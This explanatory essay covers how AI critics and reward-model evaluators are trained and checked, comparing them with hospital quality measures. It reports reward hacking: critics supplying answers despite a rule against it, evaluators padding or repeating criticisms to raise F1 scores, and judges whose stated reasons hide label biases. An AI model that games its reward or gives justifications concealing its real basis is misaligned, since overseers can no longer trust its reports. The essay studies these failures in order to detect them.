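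Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are correct. If the critic urges changes to all of them, the actor fixes 10 of the 40 wrong drafts and makes 15 of the 60 correct ones wrong. The table gives the critic's total under each reward for three ways it could behave.

| What the critic does | $R_{\text{refine}}$ (correct revisions) | $R_{\Delta}$ | $R_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every draft | 60 | 0 | 12 |
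| Urges changes to every draft | 55 | −5 | 19 |
| Urges changes only to wrong drafts | 70 | 10 | 22 |

All three rewards are highest for the critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A critic that can't tell them apart scores higher under the first two rewards if it approves every answer. Under the third, it scores higher if it urges changes to every answer, even though five fewer answers end up correct.

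Xi and colleagues saw both patterns in training. With $R_{\text{refine}}$ and $R_{\Delta}$, the actor spoiled fewer correct answers, but the critic became what Xi and colleagues call overly conservative and got little better at helping the actor repair wrong ones. With $R_{\text{correction}}$, the actor repaired more wrong answers but kept spoiling correct ones, because the critic had become too aggressive. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either correct drafts or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest this happens because the rewards depend on what the actor does and never directly on the critic's verdict.

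These critics were still useful. In the main GSM8K experiment, the actor answered 66.0% of questions correctly by itself and 69.1% with a critic trained only on examples. With critics trained by two established methods that reward only the revision, one of them CTRL, it reached 70.5% and 70.6%. But these methods barely improved the accuracy of the critics' verdicts, which rose from 76.3% to 77.6% and 76.7%. When Xi and colleagues also rewarded correct verdicts, the actor reached 75.9%, so rewarding revisions alone had missed a good deal of the possible improvement.

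CTRL did better on code, its original setting. But Xie and colleagues found that the critic's verdicts changed during reinforcement learning in a way that partly resembles Xi and colleagues' result. The critic's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, rose from 41.3 to 45.0 for recognising one class of program and fell from 95.5 to 93.2 for the other. The average rose only from 68.6 to 69.1.

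CTRL's initial training examples may have kept its critic from becoming too conservative or too aggressive. The examples drew on actual test results, so the critic had already learned a good deal about which programs work before reinforcement learning began. Xi and colleagues selected their examples by whether the revision was correct, which teaches a critic less directly how to judge the draft.

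### Harm that the measure does not count

A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. If hospitals responded to the readmission penalties by refusing to readmit patients who needed to return, the readmission rate would fall while some of those patients died.

MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, reviewed the evidence on whether this happened. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaths from heart failure within 30 days of discharge rose slightly nationwide between 2010 and 2014. They suggested that the programme might be responsible, because its penalties coincided with the rise and were large compared with Medicare's penalties for high mortality. Wadhera and colleagues later reported more deaths after discharge among patients hospitalized for heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those hospitalized for heart attacks.

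MedPAC considered the literature mixed. It noted that Gupta and colleagues had not examined deaths in hospital. If more dying patients went home for their last days, deaths after discharge would rise even if total deaths stayed the same. Patients admitted with heart failure might also have become sicker in ways the risk adjustment missed. The readmission programme could have caused this, since a hospital that stops admitting milder cases is left with sicker patients on average.

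Comparing hospitals is more informative than looking at the national trend, which can't show whether the programme caused deaths, because every part of the country got it at about the same time. If preventing readmissions killed patients, deaths should have risen most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most. MedPAC cites a study of heart failure that made this comparison, and the results did not support that claim. The case against the penalties is therefore weaker than the case against New York's report cards, where Dranove and colleagues could compare New York with other states.

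Something very similar can happen in AI training, because a reward covers only what somebody decided to score. CTRL's reward, for instance, gave no extra credit for speed, so a program could become slower without penalty if it stayed within the time limit. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with the CTRL critic's advice ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first drafts and 8.9% of programs revised with GPT-4o's advice. The programs revised with the CTRL critic's advice still had the highest pass rate of the three groups.

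One of the sample critiques from Xie and colleagues suggests how this can happen. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft program used a fast method but counted some substrings twice. The critic recommended checking every substring with nested loops, which gives the right count but takes much longer on a long string. A better critique would have recommended keeping the fast method and subtracting the duplicates.

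Training can also harm text that the reward model never scores. Baldo and colleagues' reward models scored only the final answer, but repetitive patterns spread to the reasoning that the trained model wrote beforehand. Developers read such reasoning to monitor models, and it becomes less useful for this if training fills it with stock phrases.

### Critics that supply the answer

When a reward is based on the revision, a critic can earn it either by explaining what is wrong or by solving the problem and telling the actor what to write. Supplying the answer can even earn a higher reward. Suppose that a critic can solve half of the problems itself and that the actor copies a supplied solution correctly 95% of the time. The critic then earns an average reward of about 0.48 by writing out its own solutions. Suppose also that it can correctly diagnose 70% of the faults, but the actor turns a correct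 diagnosis into a working program only half the time. The critic then earns an average of 0.35 by giving diagnoses. Training would favour the solutions, even though this critic is better at finding faults than at solving problems. Diagnosis earns less because the actor often fails to use it, and the actor was also the limiting factor in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on feedback.

Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this by including the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions" in the CTRL critic's prompt. The critic had to write an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. But the reward included no penalty for breaking the rule, so if a critique that gave a solution led to a working program, training made similar critiques more likely. Critiques could be up to 768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which is enough for a short program.

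Xie and colleagues did not measure how often their critic supplied solutions or how much of its success depended on them. In one of their samples, the task is to decide whether any circle of numbers matches a list of which neighbouring numbers are equal. The critic recommends a data structure and describes, step by step, how to process the list and check for contradictions. It gives no code, but the actor has little left to do except translate the steps into a program. Another sample is an ordinary diagnosis that the program tests the wrong condition. Three samples are too few to show which kind of critique is more common.

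Some evidence suggests that the CTRL critic does more than supply its own solutions. It improved GPT-4o's results on CodeContests, although the model it was built from solved far fewer of those problems than GPT-4o did. If the critic had mostly been supplying complete solutions, it should often have replaced good programs with worse ones. However, training might also have made the critic better at solving problems, and Xie and colleagues did not report how often it succeeded on its own.

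Polezhaev and colleagues provide the clearest sign that training can push a critic towards giving answers. Their mathematics critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the actor to follow. No one has measured how much of a typical critic's gain comes from this. One way to find out would be to give the actor the problem and the critique but not the draft. A diagnosis is of little use without the draft it refers to, so if the actor did just as well without the draft, the critique must have contained most of a solution.

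A user who only wants a working program may not mind where the solution came from. The source matters more when developers want a critic to help people check work that the critic could not have produced. A critic that earns its reward by solving problems will be little help with problems it can't solve.

### Correct verdicts with worse reasons

Evaluators that give only verdicts have no actor to pass answers to. Training usually rewards them for label accuracy, regardless of their reasons. Two groups have examined how this training affects the evaluators' written reasons.

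*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training generative reward models on pairs of replies for which human experts had recorded a preference and their reasons. The models listed their own reasons, but one version was rewarded only for matching the experts' preferences. The researchers then measured what share of the experts' reasons appeared in the model's list.

On general prompts, that share fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1% after. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, which different people had annotated, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The fall was larger on creative writing, the kind of task least likely to have an answer key.

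Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked each reason for seven common flaws. Most strikingly, the share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Reasons that concerned only style and reasons that nobody could check also became more common. The Qwen team suspects that the trained model often picks the winner first and then praises it.

The team attributes the decline to careful checking earning almost no extra reward. Finding the exact line where a program goes wrong takes a lot of reasoning, while writing "Response B is more detailed" takes very little, and both earn the same reward if B is the preferred reply. Label accuracy did not reveal the decline, because during training it rose almost identically for this model and for another that also had to give good reasons.

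The figures show that the written reasons got worse, but not that the judgments behind them did. One-sided praise can be true, and a model that stops describing its comparisons may still be making them. Even so, people who rely on the written reasons to check a verdict have less information to use.

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline with a different measure. They trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on labels alone and measured spurious correctness as a share of all correct verdicts. Each cell of the table gives the percentage before and after training.

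| Test | 14B: label accuracy | 14B: spurious correctness | 8B: label accuracy | 8B: spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 |

For every 1,000 pairs of replies in HelpSteer3, the larger model gave 14 more correct verdicts after training. But the number of correct verdicts with matching reasons fell from 445 to 401. Its spurious correctness also rose by almost nine points on each of the other two tests, where its accuracy hardly changed.

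The smaller model's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and correct verdicts with matching reasons rose from 62.4% to 66.1% of all pairs. Training on labels therefore doesn't always damage an evaluator's reasons. It may do more damage when a model has little accuracy left to gain, as the larger one did, but two models are too few to establish that.

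## Checking an evaluator's reasoning directly

An evaluator that picks between two replies at random will be right about half the time. Suppose an evaluator reasons soundly on 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It gets 60 right by reasoning and about 20 by luck, so its label accuracy is about 80%. About a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses, but you can't tell this from the accuracy figure alone.

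Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that the two-way choice itself is the problem. Simple arithmetic supports them. If an evaluator reasons soundly on a share $s$ of its cases and guesses among $k$ equally likely answers on the rest, the unsound share of its correct answers is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+(k-1)s}$$

With $s = 0.6$, this is 25% for two possible answers, 14% for four, and less than 0.1% for an AIME problem, whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A correct AIME answer is therefore much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct choice between two replies. Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they can't do this with a comparison of two replies.

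An evaluator can also do better than guessing without reasoning any better. Suppose the longer reply is the right choice in 70% of the 40 pairs that the evaluator can't judge. If it always picks the longer reply in those pairs, its label accuracy rises to 88%, and the unsound share of its correct verdicts rises to 32%. Repeating each comparison with the replies in the opposite order would expose many random guesses, but not a preference for length.

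Finding the unsound verdicts means reading the rationales. People can't read them all, so researchers use a meta-judge, usually another model, to check each rationale.

### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes MetaJudge, a procedure Alibaba's Qwen team used to measure how training on labels alone worsened an evaluator's reasons. The researchers took 250 reply pairs from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a public collection of experts' preferences and their reasons for them. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, leaving out vague remarks and duplicates. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points and checked 93 cases by hand.

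The evaluator under test gives a verdict and its five most important reasons. Another model then scores how well each reason $j$ matches each expert point $i$, with $s_{ij}$ running from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" might partly match several expert points, so each reason can count towards only one point, and each point can have only one matching reason. The rationale consistency score uses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

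$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of reply pairs and $n_k$ is the number of expert points for pair $k$. Suppose there are two expert points and two reasons. The first reason matches the points at 1.0 and 0.8, and the second matches them at 0.9 and 0. Pairing the first reason with the second point and the second reason with the first point gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, while the other pairing gives 1.0 + 0 = 1.0. The score uses the higher total, so this reply pair scores 1.7/2 = 0.85.

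In one example, a user asks for powerful advertisements for "Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Reply A offers four slogans with hashtags, and reply B offers three short advertisements with emojis. The expert prefers B and makes four points:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
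- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose B. o3 scores three out of four because it finds the missing product name, the excess length and B's omission. o3-mini praises B's emojis, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which describes the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters". It never checks whether they are that short, and it scores zero.

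The Qwen team tested 19 models this way, and the best scored only about 0.4. The label accuracy of o3-mini was close to o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly matched Gemini 3 Pro on label accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

MetaJudge seems to rank evaluators consistently. Its scores were almost identical whichever of two quite different models did the matching ($R^2 = 0.983$). Its rankings were also similar on a separate set of creative writing prompts with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

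A bigger concern is that the score doesn't penalize false reasons. It measures how many of the expert's points the evaluator found, so a false reason only takes up one of the five places on the list. The limit of five also means that an evaluator can't score above 0.71 on a pair with seven expert points, so part of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from the test itself.

### Comparing the main points of two critiques

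Wang and colleagues also use the human critiques in HelpSteer3, but they do penalise extra points. A model extracts the core arguments from the human critique and from the evaluator's critique, leaving out minor quibbles. Precision $P$ is the share of the evaluator's points that the human also made, and recall $R$ is the share of the human's points that the evaluator also made. The F1 score combines them:

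$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When they use this score in training, Wang and colleagues count a critique as sound if its F1 is above 0.5.

One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The evaluator calls both answers factually correct and picks A because it lists several connected causes. The human also prefers A, but because B contains errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The evaluator reached the right verdict but missed the errors that led the human to it.

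The table shows how often correct verdicts came with unsound critiques on HelpSteer3. The last column, calculated from the label accuracies, shows what the rate would be if every verdict without sound reasoning were a coin flip.

| Evaluator | Label accuracy | Unsound share of correct verdicts | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
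| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

The coin-flip model predicts the order correctly and the sizes roughly. The two stronger evaluators have more unsound verdicts than it predicts, possibly because they use cues that beat chance or because the check rejects some good critiques. When models instead solved competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, their correct answers very rarely had invalid working, which fits the argument about two-way choices.

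Wang and colleagues then tested whether a meta-judge needs the human critique. They labelled 49 evaluator critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and measured how often different methods agreed with the labels.

| Model doing the check | No human critique | F1 with all human points | F1 with core human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
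| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer in 45 cases when it compared core points and in 36 when it checked unaided. The sample is small, but human critiques helped all three models by a wide margin. Without one, GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. The critiques helped the weaker models most, probably because comparing two lists of arguments is easier than deciding from scratch whether an argument is right.

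The test may still make the comparison methods look better than they are. If the people who labelled the 49 cases had read the human critiques first, they may have been more likely to approve evaluator critiques that resembled them.

### Checking a rationale against one reference

In R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, a meta-judge gives the evaluator's rationale a single pass or fail. It reads a reference rationale and picks out the decisive differences between the two replies, ignoring generic remarks. It then looks for those differences in the evaluator's rationale, and passes it if the core logic agrees, even in different words. If the decisive difference in the reference is a calculation error in one reply, and the evaluator criticizes only tone, the rationale fails. A vague statement that one reply is "more detailed" also fails.

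Spurious correctness, in Lai and colleagues' figures, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationales fail this check. They also report a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

The evaluator that reasons soundly on 60 pairs and guesses on 40 has a label accuracy of 80%, spurious correctness of 25% and a fidelity score of 60%. In this simple case, the fidelity score equals the share of pairs on which the evaluator reasons soundly.

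The table gives results on HelpSteer3, in per cent. RRM-32B is a specialised generative reward model, and the others are general-purpose models.

| Evaluator | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without extended reasoning | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
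| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

Label accuracy varies by less than five points among these evaluators, while the fidelity score varies by 43 points. The wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between the evaluators, and it doesn't show whether fidelity predicts the performance of models trained with them.

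Lai and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. This holds for the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and small Qwen models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher spurious correctness with extended reasoning on all three of their benchmarks.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues found unsound reasoning behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, while Lai and colleagues found it behind 12.4%. R-Align checks whether the evaluator found the decisive difference, so a rationale can pass even if it contains many irrelevant points, which would lower its F1 score. Rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, but each method can still be used to compare evaluators.

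Gemini 3 Pro served as the meta-judge for these results. On 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, Gemini's decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90). The annotators used the same reference rationales, so this tested how well Gemini compared Qwen3-14B's reasoning with the references, not whether the references were correct.

### Checking for invented faults

In mathematics, a meta-judge can often work without a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained an evaluator, called a verifier, to assess written proofs. The verifier lists any faults it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal ones. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

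There are only three possible scores, so a verifier can still guess the right one by luck. It could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists, whether the analysis describes it accurately, and whether the faults justify the score.

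Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its third step and deserves a 0. Different analyses of it would fare as follows.

| What the verifier reports | Verifier's score for the proof | Meta-verifier's grade for the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | 0 | 1 |
| The gap and a sign error that does not exist | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the sign error that does not exist | 0 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 1 |

The last grade is deliberate. The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. It is meant to catch invented faults, and the expert's score already catches a verifier that approves a bad proof. MetaJudge has the opposite gap, since it rewards an evaluator for finding the expert's points but barely penalises invented ones. A developer who used only one of these checks could approve a poor evaluator.

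After Shao and colleagues added the meta-verifier's grades to the training reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Someone checking only the scores would have missed the improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and the final grades, so some of the rise may come from analyses that earn higher grades from it without being better.

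Shao and colleagues also used these checks to label new proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof and, for every analysis that reported faults, several verdicts from the meta-verifier. If majority votes confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received that low score. If they confirmed no reported faults, it received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

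The approach relies on a reported fault being easier to check than to find. Someone told that step three divides by zero can look at step three. Judging a reason for preferring one letter of sympathy to another is harder, because the stated fact may be true and still not matter. In the example of the failed presentation, Reply A did have bullet points, but a meta-judge without a reference has to decide how much they should count. This may be why the unaided models did poorly in Wang and colleagues' test. Unlike the meta-verifier, those models also had no special training for the task, so the subject matter may explain only part of the difference.

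### Reasons that the reference lacks

Lai and colleagues believe that good rationales rarely fail just because they differ from the reference. Their results offer some support, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic do well against references that a Google model wrote. But strong models may do well because they write longer rationales that mention everything a reference is likely to contain.

MetaJudge reports a less encouraging result on the same collection of expert preferences, with the best models naming only about 40% of the experts' points. The models may be missing a lot, or experts may differ widely in what they write down. The score would be much easier to interpret if we also knew what share of one expert's points a second expert names. In the creative writing set, three people annotated each of 350 samples, and the researchers removed the samples on which the annotators disagreed,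 leaving 207. This makes the test cleaner, but it also excludes the cases in which reasonable people see things differently.

Expert points can also be doubtful. The user who wanted advertisements for "Tips" set a limit of 100 without saying whether it meant characters or words. A's four slogans together contain fewer than 100 words, so A stayed within the limit if the user meant words. In that case, an evaluator that judged this correctly would lose a point.

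Human references are also expensive. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for about 36,000 of the roughly 164,000 reply pairs in their main training set, so they trained another model to predict the missing soundness scores. The Qwen team points out that annotators who already explain their preferences need only write their reasons as separate points, but most collections contain no explanations.

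Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the missing references. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human reviewers into one rationale. For their other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, they gave it only the replies and the label, and asked it to explain why the labelled reply was better. If it found no important difference, they told it to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justified the label.

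Writing reference reasons to fit a known label is risky because the label may be wrong, or right for a reason the model can't identify. When Gemini 3 Pro judged PPE-Preference without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of them, so for more than a third of the pairs it wrote reasons for a verdict it did not reach by itself. Some of those references may be the after-the-fact justifications that the meta-judge is supposed to catch. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%, but these figures probably understate the true rates because it wrote the references, acted as the meta-judge and was one of the evaluators tested. The HelpSteer3 references are more trustworthy because they start from human comments.

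### Padding and repetition

Evaluators can learn to game these checks too. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their evaluator for recall, the share of the human's points that it found. The evaluator learned to write far too many criticisms. Its reward rose, but its results on separate benchmarks got worse.

F1 discourages listing extra criticisms because each one that doesn't match the human critique lowers precision. Suppose a human critique has four core points. An evaluator that lists 20 criticisms, including all four, has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. An evaluator that lists only three of the four points and nothing else has an F1 of 0.86.

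During longer training runs, however, the evaluator learned to raise F1 too. It repeated identical criticisms, its responses became extremely long and its verdicts became less accurate. Wang and colleagues don't explain exactly how repetition raised the score, but arithmetic shows one way it could. Suppose the human makes two core points, and the evaluator makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4, so the critique counts as unsound. If the evaluator states the matching point twice more and the model doing the comparison counts each repetition, three of its five points match. Precision rises to 0.6 and F1 to 0.55, so the critique now counts as sound.

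Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparison model to look for repeated arguments first. MetaJudge's one-to-one rule stops a repeated reason from earning credit twice. Its limit of five reasons also prevents padding, but the Qwen team applied that limit only in testing, not in training.

### When the stated reason did not produce the verdict

All these methods examine what an evaluator wrote, which may be an inaccurate record of how it reached its verdict. An evaluator could choose a reply because it is longer and then write a rationale about accuracy that any expert would endorse.

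One way to find hidden influences on a verdict is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories to judge. They added made-up labels for each text's date or author, then swapped the labels.

GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer in 42%. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the dates. It also favoured answers labelled as the work of an expert. The two models were supposed to justify each choice, but in their justifications they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

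Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six evaluators and more kinds of label, including the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most evaluators still rarely or never mentioned the labels. When Claude 3 Haiku judged the stories, swapping the dates changed how often it chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but it never mentioned the dates.

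Gemma 3 and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual questions, mentioning the dates in 46% and 57% of their justifications. The dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not remove their influence. An evaluator's justifications may also reveal an influence on one kind of task but not on another. On the stories, the dates moved both models' choices by about 30 points, but Gemma 3 never mentioned them and Qwen3 did so only 5% of the time.

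The date labels were somewhat relevant to the factual questions, because an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but much less so to the stories. An evaluator could reasonably consider the date when judging a factual answer, but it should then say so.

A more serious limitation is that the evaluators in both experiments had to give a short answer with the choice before the reason. A language model writes in order, so a reason that comes after the choice can't have helped produce it. Generative reward models usually write their reasons first, so those reasons could influence the verdict. The evaluators are also much less capable than current models.

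In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a different procedure would help. They had five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) judge pairs of summaries. One language model had written both summaries in each pair to say the same thing in different words, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising method. In the procedure that worked best, the evaluator first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text in support. It then scored each summary from these notes alone, without being able to change them, and the scores determined the verdict.

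When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, evaluators that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76 to 85% of cases. Those that were only told to consider the four criteria did so in 76 to 82%. With fixed notes, the figure fell to between 5 and 22%. Fixed notes also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With fixed notes, 15 to 26% of explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising extra detail, compared with 30 to 55% for direct verdicts and 48 to 70% for evaluators given only the criteria. Asking evaluators to consider criteria without requiring evidence seems to have given them more ways to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

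Part of the improvement comes from frequent ties. With fixed notes and no labels, the evaluators called 82 to 94% of the pairs a tie, while those giving direct verdicts almost never did. A tie was the right answer for summaries with the same content, and an evaluator that keeps answering "tie" will rarely change its verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well fixed notes keep verdicts stable when one summary is better. Tapwal and colleagues also give no margins of error.

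They report that explanations changed a great deal when labels appeared, even if the verdict stayed the same. The measured distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is questionable because two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5, and explanations of the same pair of summaries should score lower. The results on changed verdicts are better evidence.

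A critique can be true and useful to the actor that receives it even if it doesn't reflect how the evaluator reached its verdict. But the model being trained never receives a reward model's rationale, so the rationale's soundness is reassuring only if the verdict depended on it. Developers can test this by editing the feature the rationale names. For example, if the stated reason for preferring a reply is its bullet points, they can rewrite the bullets as prose and run the evaluator again. If the evaluator still prefers that reply, the bullets weren't necessary to its choice, and its explanation was at best incomplete.

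## How well process measures predict patient outcomes

Checking an evaluator's reasons is most useful if sound reasoning tends to produce good results. Hospital process measures depend on a similar assumption. Trials have shown that aspirin reduces deaths from heart attacks, so a hospital that gives it to its heart attack patients should have fewer deaths among them. Since 2004, nearly all acute care hospitals in the United States have reported how often they give recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, so researchers can check whether the hospitals that follow the recommendations most often have the lowest death rates.

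### Four tests in American hospitals

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared heart attack care at 962 hospitals with their 30-day death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The process measures included aspirin, beta blockers (drugs that slow the heart), advice to quit smoking, and how quickly doctors restored blood flow to the heart. Some of these measures were correlated with death rates, but together the measures explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

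*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates, calculated from Medicare claims, with the scores that Medicare publishes for patients to consult. It covered ten measures at 3,657 hospitals. For heart attacks, death rates at hospitals scoring at the 75th percentile were 0.5 percentage points lower in hospital, 0.6 points lower within 30 days and 1.2 points lower within a year than at those scoring at the 25th. The differences were at most 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.5 points for pneumonia. According to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*, an official at the Medicare agency replied that the researchers would probably have found larger differences if they had examined all 22 of its measures.

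Peterson, Roe and colleagues (2006) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes*, a study of 64,775 patients with unstable angina or the more common type of heart attack at 350 hospitals. The typical hospital in the lowest quarter for adherence gave nine recommended treatments in 63% of the cases that called for them, compared with 82% in the highest quarter. The odds of dying in hospital were 36% lower in the highest quarter before risk adjustment and 19% lower after it, so differences between patients accounted for roughly half of the gap. Each ten-percentage-point increase in adherence was associated with 10% lower adjusted odds of death (95% confidence interval 3 to 16%).

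The two studies found associations of similar size, although Peterson and colleagues call theirs strong and Bradley and colleagues stress how little theirs explains. The 6% of variation explained in Bradley and colleagues' study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. In Peterson and colleagues' data, the correlation between overall adherence and hospital mortality was −0.30, which corresponds to 9%. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.30 means that a hospital with above-average adherence has about a 60% chance of below-average mortality, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

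Gregg Fonarow and colleagues followed 5,791 heart failure patients from 91 hospitals for 60 to 90 days after discharge. Unlike the first two studies, which compared hospitals, this one compared patients who did and didn't receive each kind of care. Citeline's *Research In Brief* reports that only two treatments, both drugs prescribed at discharge, predicted fewer deaths or readmissions. One was an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug, and the other was a beta blocker, which was not yet on the official list of five measures. Patients prescribed beta blockers had a 27% lower rate of death or readmission. Patient Care Online notes that the hospitals had volunteered and that some treatments may need more than 90 days to show a benefit.

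Other studies have equally mixed results. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) summarises a Harvard study in which high process scores were associated with 7 to 15% lower odds of death for each of three conditions. A systematic review by Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007) covered 36 studies that tested 51 relationships between quality of care and adjusted mortality. Better care was associated with lower mortality in 26 of them and with higher mortality in 9, and the other 16 showed no correlation.

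### Why proven treatments explain so little

A treatment can save lives and still explain almost none of the difference between hospitals. Parast, Doyle and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges in Assessing the Process–Outcome Link in Practice*, show this with beta blockers. In trials with more than 20,000 heart attack patients, the drugs reduced mortality by 1.2 percentage points. This compares giving them to everyone with giving them to no one, but real hospitals differ much less. In 2004 a hospital at the 25th percentile prescribed beta blockers to 87% of eligible patients at discharge, and one at the 75th percentile prescribed them to 97%. The expected difference in mortality, in percentage points, is only

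$$1.2 \times (0.97 - 0.87) = 0.12$$

If about 10% of patients die, a study would need nearly a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Hospitals' scores have become even more alike since then. Doyle and colleagues report that the average score on a set of seven process measures rose from 73.2 out of 100 in 2005 to 97.8 in 2015, while the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.4. Patients benefit when every hospital gives a proven treatment, but the score then does little to distinguish one hospital from another.

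When nearly everyone gets a treatment, the few who don't are also likely to be unusual. Britain's National Health Service lets family doctors exclude patients from its measures if a treatment would be unsuitable for them. Parast and colleagues cite a study in which doctors excluded a median of 5.3% of patients. US measures had no such provision, so at a hospital with a score of 95%, most of the untreated patients may be those the doctors were right not to treat. Any difference in survival between them and the treated patients would then be due more to differences between the patients than to the treatment.

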